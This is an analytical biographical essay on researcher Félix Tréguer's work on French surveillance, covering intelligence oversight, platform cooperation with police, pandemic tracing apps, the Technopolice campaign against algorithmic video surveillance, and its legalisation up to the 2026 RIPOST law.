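The history of the black boxes suggests that the CNCTR was stronger than this list implies. The government installed the first only in 2017, and by 2021 there were two or three, which scanned only telephone metadata. Intelligence officials had wanted to scan full web addresses, which can reveal what a person is reading, but the commission objected and prevented this until the 2021 reform explicitly allowed it. The commission also reported that the government had never gone against one of its opinions. It therefore had influence over the requests it saw, and Tréguer's criticism is strongest on the matters that the law prevented it from seeing.

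Joseph Cannataci, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, had written after a visit in 2017 that France set a good example internationally. Tréguer found this surprisingly optimistic, though the two favored fairly similar remedies. Cannataci's formal report, *Visit to France* (2021), recommended further reform to entrench the commission's powers.

Tréguer took a harder line in *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity* (2023), which he edited with Bigo and Mc Cluskey. The book argues that oversight can help states justify secret violence and avoid punishment for it. In a review, Peter Grace wondered whether this framing would create urgency or simply divide people.

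### Companies inside the state

The Act of 2015 depends on private companies because they own the cables and hold the data. In *Seeing like Big Tech*, Tréguer (2019) examines how this dependence affects the state. The title adapts *Seeing Like a State*, in which James C. Scott described how governments simplify society into maps, measures and statistics to rule it. Tréguer argues that governments now need the methods of Google or Facebook to do this, because so much of life leaves digital traces.

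Tréguer opens with a businessman who asked in 1831 to build a private telegraph line from Calais to London. The director of the state telegraph refused because the government had to be the first to know important news. By the end of the century, private companies were helping to build and run the networks, and states had learned to work through them. He expects states to work through the large American technology companies in the same way, even though their founders' culture was suspicious of government.

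After Snowden's disclosures, these companies presented themselves as defenders of their users. They added encryption and went to court against some government demands. Tréguer thinks they did this partly because of sincere pressure from their engineers and partly to win back customers. He lists what makes a company more likely to resist, such as competition and dependence on users' trust, and what makes it more likely to cooperate, such as public contracts and the threat of criminal penalties. After the attacks of 2015, the companies moved towards cooperation.

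His best evidence is the number of requests for user data from the French authorities. In the first half of 2013 Google received 2,011 and complied with 49% of them. In the first half of 2017 it received 5,661 and complied with 63%. Facebook's figures went from 1,547 requests and 39% to 4,700 and 74%. The number of successful requests therefore grew about 3.6 times at Google and 5.8 times at Facebook. (Tréguer describes these as increases of 360% and 570%, which is a slip: the increases were about 260% and 480%.)

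Tréguer worries more about online censorship because it can bypass the law entirely. Europol, the EU's police agency, reports terrorist material to the platforms, which decide whether it breaks their own terms of use. No judge is involved, and software does a growing share of the work. Tréguer calls such arrangements "hybrid rule", in which governments gain power through companies while escaping the safeguards that would bind their own officials.

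He then extends the argument to the whole administration. In 2016 France's domestic intelligence agency hired Palantir, an American data analysis company, to search material seized in house raids. French reformers talked of a "startup nation" and wanted ministries to collect and process data as the platforms do. He says that even those who called for independence from American companies were copying those companies' model.

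The evidence for this last step is thinner. A rise in data requests shows that police wanted more from the platforms and got it, often through ordinary legal procedures, but a few contracts and slogans do not establish that ministries now work like Google. Tréguer himself doubts that data-driven government works well. Although he once sent amendments to parliament as a legal analyst, he thinks legal and technical reforms will only contain its worst effects, and he ends by saying that people first need "to get off and stop the machine". He does not explain who would do this, or which public uses of computing should survive.

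### The pandemic

On 26 March 2020 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that using people's digital traces against Covid-19 was not part of French culture. On 2 June the government launched StopCovid, a contact-tracing smartphone app. In *The Virus of Surveillance*, Tréguer (2021) uses such reversals to argue that surveillance in liberal and authoritarian states differed more in degree than in nature.

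Tréguer argues that governments responding to the pandemic in 2020 extended methods they already had, rather than creating a new kind of power. Following Foucault, he recalls that early modern towns fought plague by dividing up streets and inspecting residents, and that identity papers developed partly to stop people from fleeing infected areas.

One effect was to bring companies further into public health. The StopCovid team included the defence company Thales and the telecoms operator Orange. The government presented the app as a matter of "digital sovereignty", but at launch the app used a Google test to check that users were human, and the test sent their IP addresses to Google. The state also planned to gather the nation's health data on Microsoft's servers.

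Health also became a justification for police technology. In the first five weeks of lockdown, French police carried out 15.5 million checks and issued nearly a million fines. They began to use drones widely, without detailed rules, and in April the interior ministry sought to buy more than 600.

Tréguer cites Israel as an example of weakened legal protection. The government there used a secret anti-terrorist system to track people who might be infected. The Supreme Court objected, mainly because no detailed law governed the system, and parliament soon passed one. The case closely resembles what happened in France in 2015.

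He concludes that the pandemic deepened "authoritarian liberalism", a term from the German jurist Hermann Heller for a state that protects business while tightening its control over society. The article is more convincing about how quickly surveillance spread than about whether it was justified. Tréguer says digital tools did little to prevent the disaster, but he does not weigh what any of them contributed to public health against their harm to freedom. He also suggests that the low use of tracing apps across Europe was a quiet form of resistance. Some people surely distrusted their governments, but others may have had no suitable phone or seen no benefit, and download figures do not show people's reasons.

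## Police technology, AI and present roles, 2019 to 2026

Tréguer had already spent two years gathering documents on police technology when French police began flying drones over locked-down streets in 2020. He came to the subject through his activism with La Quadrature du Net. While fighting surveillance laws, its members gradually noticed that city police were adopting methods that states and large companies had first used on the internet. Tréguer describes this in an interview, Lecoquierre and Tréguer's *Villes sous contrôle et technologisation du maintien de l'ordre* (2021).

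### From Marseille to a national campaign

In late 2017 the group learned from the press that Marseille was planning a "Big Data Observatory of Public Tranquillity". Early in 2018 it asked the town hall for the documents, which arrived a few weeks later. Tréguer writes in *Everybody Hates the Technopolice* that the city wanted to combine data from the police, transport networks, hospitals and social media so that officials could analyse past events, assess the present and anticipate future events. He called this predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime or disorder is likely.

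Another source gave them the outline of a project in Nice, where the defence company Thales led a group of fifteen companies and research bodies. The project would feed as much existing data as possible into a command centre to detect "weak signals" of trouble. They searched further and found that Huawei was offering Valenciennes free software to spot suspicious behaviour on camera. Saint-Étienne planned to put microphones in a working-class district and send a drone to film the scene when they picked up a suspicious noise. French media were covering facial recognition in China and predictive policing in the United States, but said almost nothing about these "safe city" projects at home. The sociologist Myrtille Picaud also studied the projects in Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes in *Peur sur la ville* (2021), so evidence that they were spreading also comes from outside the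 campaign.

About half a dozen people launched Technopolice in September 2019, with La Quadrature coordinating. The name plays on both "police" and *polis*, the Greek word for a city. A friend in the group suggested it one evening, and the next day the group discovered that the interior ministry already used it for twice-yearly meetings between police and industry. A few months before the launch, the group received an invitation to the next meeting, on the "social acceptability" of facial recognition, and attended. Tréguer remembers a tense debate and useful information about current projects.

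### How the research works

Tréguer approaches Technopolice as action research, in which researchers work with and in support of a campaign. While at CERI, he presented the method at a European workshop in the paper *Doing Action-Research on Algorithmic Urban Policing* (Tréguer, 2021). The method relies on freedom of information requests and newer French laws on "algorithmic transparency". The campaigners made the requests easy to copy, so people in any city could send one to their town hall.

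Local groups choose their own actions but share what they find. A public forum lets residents, journalists and researchers compare documents and discuss tactics. Slides from Technopolice (2022) also list a searchable document database, a page naming the companies involved, and a secure channel for people who work on the projects to leak information. The groups then use the documents in talks and leaflets. In earlier slides, Technopolice (2020) used Marseille's specifications and a trade guide to show what the two southern cities wanted automated cameras to do.

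Campaigners also use the documents in lawsuits, which produce more documents because local authorities have to defend themselves in writing. In one early case, the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region wanted to test facial recognition at high school gates with the American company Cisco. The region told the CNIL, the French data protection authority, that staff cuts had left the schools short of people to watch the entrances. The CNIL at first seemed ready to accept the project under certain conditions, but the campaigners went to court and got it banned.

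In May 2020 they won a ruling against the Paris police, who had been using drones to enforce the lockdown without a sufficiently detailed law. The head of the Paris police ignored the ruling that summer, so they sued again and won again. The government soon backed a "global security" bill to legalise police drones, and the flights resumed in April 2022.

In the 2021 paper, Tréguer acknowledges that winning cases was speeding up legalisation, a pattern that resembles the Snowden paradox. When judges ban something only because no law covers it, the government can pass a law allowing it. The rulings still gained the campaigners time and forced parliament to debate in public what police and town halls had begun quietly.

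### Marseille after the first request

Marseille gave the contract for its observatory to Engie Ineo, a subsidiary of the energy company Engie, and received €600,000 for the project from European regional funds. The contract required the company to supply engineers, sociologists to study police work and fit the software to it, and a lawyer to write the data protection analyses and draft agreements with the organisations providing data. Tréguer doubted the lawyer would be very strict, because Engie Ineo had an interest in building the most complete tool possible.

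In one planned use, an official would enter the route of a protest march, and the software would check which parts the cameras covered and work out where to station police.

Marseille also bought algorithmic video surveillance, software that automatically analyses camera footage to detect people, objects or behaviour. The city wanted it to recognise people painting graffiti, for example. La Quadrature challenged the contract in court, and in August 2021 the city asked the judges to dismiss the case. In a reply, La Quadrature du Net (2022) argued that the system was disproportionate, lacked an adequate legal basis and broke the special rules on biometric data (physical traits that can identify someone). It also argued that the city had not produced a proper data protection assessment and had handed police work to a private company. The two sides were still exchanging arguments in October 2022,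 almost five years after the group first heard of the city's plans.

The observatory also survived early criticism and became M-Pulse, one of the systems that La Quadrature du Net (2025) examined in a report on predictive policing. The group calls for a ban on such systems, partly because they direct more police attention to communities that already face discrimination, and partly because nobody evaluates or supervises them properly. Tréguer was the group's research director that year, but it is uncertain how much of the report he wrote.

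The campaign made Marseille's plans public but did not stop them. The group learned much less about what the software did once installed. In the interview, Tréguer said that the group had no results from the trials or impact assessments, and that he had not been able to interview the officers who used the tools. He found it hard to say what the tools changed in practice.

### The 2024 book

Divergences published Tréguer's *Technopolice. La surveillance policière à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Police surveillance in the age of artificial intelligence") in 2024. The book combines his experiences in the campaign with investigation and theory. Julien Le Mauff reviewed it for La Vie des idées in 2025, and the English version of his review, *A Panopticon for All*, followed in February 2026.

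Tréguer's main fear in the book is the loss of anonymity. He cites a research note from the gendarmerie's officer academy, according to which facial recognition could make identity checks permanent and universal. Anyone who went out with an uncovered face would in effect be carrying an unforgeable identity card that the police could read at any moment. He had said in the interview that anonymity matters in a democracy because members of the French Resistance would not have lasted three weeks in hiding if the authorities had had facial recognition in the early 1940s.

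French police already use facial recognition widely. According to Tréguer's essay, in 2020 they ran about 400,000 searches on a criminal records database with 8 million photographs. The book describes a young Roma woman whom police arrested for shoplifting. The software found a "69% similarity" between her and someone under an order to leave France. The two did not look alike, but she received a deportation order.

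Tréguer thinks industrial policy does most to promote these systems. The state owns large stakes in French security companies, and its investment bank provided €11 million of the €25 million for the Nice project. In 2019 Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs and a former executive at the aerospace company Safran, said that France needed to experiment with facial recognition so that its industry could progress. City trials give the police new tools cheaply or for free, and give the companies real data and a chance to learn how officers work.

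Tréguer also sees a political motive. After the Yellow Vest protests, France's 2019 intelligence strategy made it a priority to anticipate and monitor social movements. Paris police joined Thales and the biometrics company Idemia in a research project to predict crowd movements, analyse suspicious behaviour and locate suspects.

The police do not always welcome the results. The book argues that officers are under pressure to meet targets and fill databases, which turns much of their job into data management. In Los Angeles, supervisors could combine GPS with PredPol, a program that maps likely crime spots, to check how long each patrol stayed where the software had sent it. Police unions there refused to let the department switch on the GPS devices.

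### Why he rejects safeguards

Tréguer's distrust of legal safeguards rests largely on the history of the CNIL. France created it in 1978, after the first big controversies over state databases, and in the 1990s it openly opposed the spread of video surveillance. After a 2004 reform, it could only advise on new government surveillance programmes, not block them. In 2018 the EU's data protection regulation removed its power to authorise or refuse local systems in advance. The book argues that the CNIL now mostly helps companies to comply with the rules. Philippe Latombe, a deputy who supports video surveillance, praised it for becoming more open-minded.

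He also argues that governments exempt a new technology from some data protection rules so that companies can experiment with it, and later make the exemption permanent. The book traces this pattern through decades of French security law and the lobbying that weakened plans for a European ban on facial recognition.

He therefore wants to abolish these technologies rather than regulate them, a position he takes from the American activist Sarah Hamid. His most encouraging example is Los Angeles, where neighbourhood groups pushed the police to hold an internal inquiry into Operation LASER, which scored how dangerous people on probation or parole were. By Tréguer's account, the inquiry concluded that the scores rested on random and racist criteria, and the police suspended the programme in April 2019. They dropped PredPol a year later, saying it cost too much and did not work well enough. Tréguer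 is warier of the citizen committees that vet police purchases in some American cities, because they could end up sharing responsibility for the technology they approve.

He would rather look for answers to crime that do not depend on the police, and calls for a "de-escalation" of security technology. The interview and the essay offer a mayor whose voters complain about crime a strong case against buying the software, but do not describe the alternatives in any detail.

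### Le Mauff's reservations

Le Mauff thinks the book combines journalism and theory well, though he finds its use of Michel Foucault's idea of the panopticon predictable. His main reservation is about its conclusion that the technopolice "is tending towards totalitarianism". In his reading, the book shows a state handing power to private interests and weakening its own role as guarantor of rights, and it is not obvious how such a state could also be moving towards total control.

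Le Mauff suggests Tréguer could have drawn more on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, whom the book cites. Schmitt distinguished a state that spreads into every part of social life from one that concentrates its strength on keeping order. Le Mauff thinks the evidence fits the second kind, which is close to the "authoritarian liberalism" in Tréguer's article on the pandemic.

The word "totalitarianism" is also hard to reconcile with Tréguer's emphasis in the essay on how badly much of the technology works. He describes bugs, incompatible software and floods of data, and borrows the philosopher Jacques Ellul's phrase "productivity bluff". Unreliable tools can still do harm, as the Roma woman's case shows, and he argues that police gain prestige from technology whether or not it works. But these points suggest arbitrary policing more than total control.

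### The case for the technology

Supporters of algorithmic video surveillance usually argue first that there are too few operators to watch all the cameras. By 2018, France had almost 100,000 cameras in public spaces. The industry's main lobby group, the Association nationale de vidéoprotection, argues that software should pick out the events that need a person's attention. Other supporters make an economic argument, such as the deputy Jean-Michel Mis, who wanted French companies to be able to compete with American and Chinese ones, particularly in biometric recognition. In its 2020 white paper, the interior ministry admitted that the public was resistant and proposed to win people over gradually through explanation and compromise.

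Tréguer replies that France has never properly evaluated the cameras it already has. Marseille's latest 500 cameras cost more than €46 million, three times the original estimate. In 2020 the national audit office found no overall correlation between cameras and either the level of street crime or the share of crimes police solve. The sociologist Laurent Mucchielli estimated that footage played an important part in only about 3% of investigations into ordinary offences.

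These figures are a good reason to doubt the cameras, but they do not show whether software would help. A supporter could argue that cameras achieve little because nobody watches most of them. Published trial results would help to settle the question, and the authorities that want the technology are the ones who could produce them. The economic argument is not relevant here, since a product can be good for French exports without making Marseille safer.

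### French law in late 2026

Parliament first legalised algorithmic video surveillance in public spaces for the 2024 Paris Olympics. La Quadrature du Net, in a guide to opposing the software, called the Olympic law a hypocritical step. Picaud had argued that big sporting events are useful for testing security technology because they seem apolitical, and that the tools can later be used to control demonstrations. By the time Le Mauff reviewed the book, the government had said it wanted to keep the software permanently.

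In July 2026 parliament passed the RIPOST law, a broad security law that also toughens penalties for illegal raves and dangerous street riding. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of it but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says that the law considerably expands police surveillance. Its list of the law's main measures begins with algorithmic video surveillance. The technology therefore still has a place in French law two years after the Olympics. Tréguer had told Lecoquierre in 2020 that the Games would probably be a key moment in making such tools legal and normal.

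### Researcher and adversary

Tréguer calls his approach "adversarial research", though he was not sure about the adjective. He borrowed it from computer security, where a researcher may act as an attacker and look for weaknesses in a system without inside information. The word also describes how some of the people he wants to study see him. Because he criticises police technology in public, some officials and companies refuse to meet him, and others tell him one thing and do another, though his reputation occasionally helps him gain access.

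He gets around these obstacles with document requests, court filings and visits to trade fairs such as Milipol. He also sees whistleblowers and even investigations under a false name as possible methods, but says researchers still need to work out rules for this kind of inquiry. Such rules seem necessary, particularly for the use of false names, since the people under study could not consent.

On impartiality, Tréguer says that all research, even in the natural sciences, reflects the researcher's social position. He thinks academic work can make activists more self-critical, and he uses history to get some distance from current events. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects researchers to have no views, but selection bias is still a problem. Campaigners look for the most worrying projects, and the documents they obtain are often plans and sales material, which tend to exaggerate what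 the technology can do. Publishing the documents is the better safeguard, because it lets people who disagree with Tréguer check his reading of them.

### Posts and recent work

In November 2025, La Quadrature du Net listed Tréguer as research director among its paid staff, which he had left in 2012. By July 2026 he was no longer on the staff list. The group gives no reason. He may still belong to it as a volunteer, because its list of volunteer members names only eight of 21.

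Tréguer's latest known position at the CNRS is associate researcher at the Centre Internet et Société. The centre's *CNRS tenured researchers* page lists him under a separate heading for associates. The page appears to date from 2024 but still describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Sciences Po, so his entry may already have been out of date.

He also still writes about AI outside policing. He is one of 21 contributors to a collection of essays and creative work on how to think about artificial intelligence, published on 19 December 2025. EUR ArTeC (2026), the French graduate school behind the book, says its subjects range from philosophy and political science to language models, translation and art.
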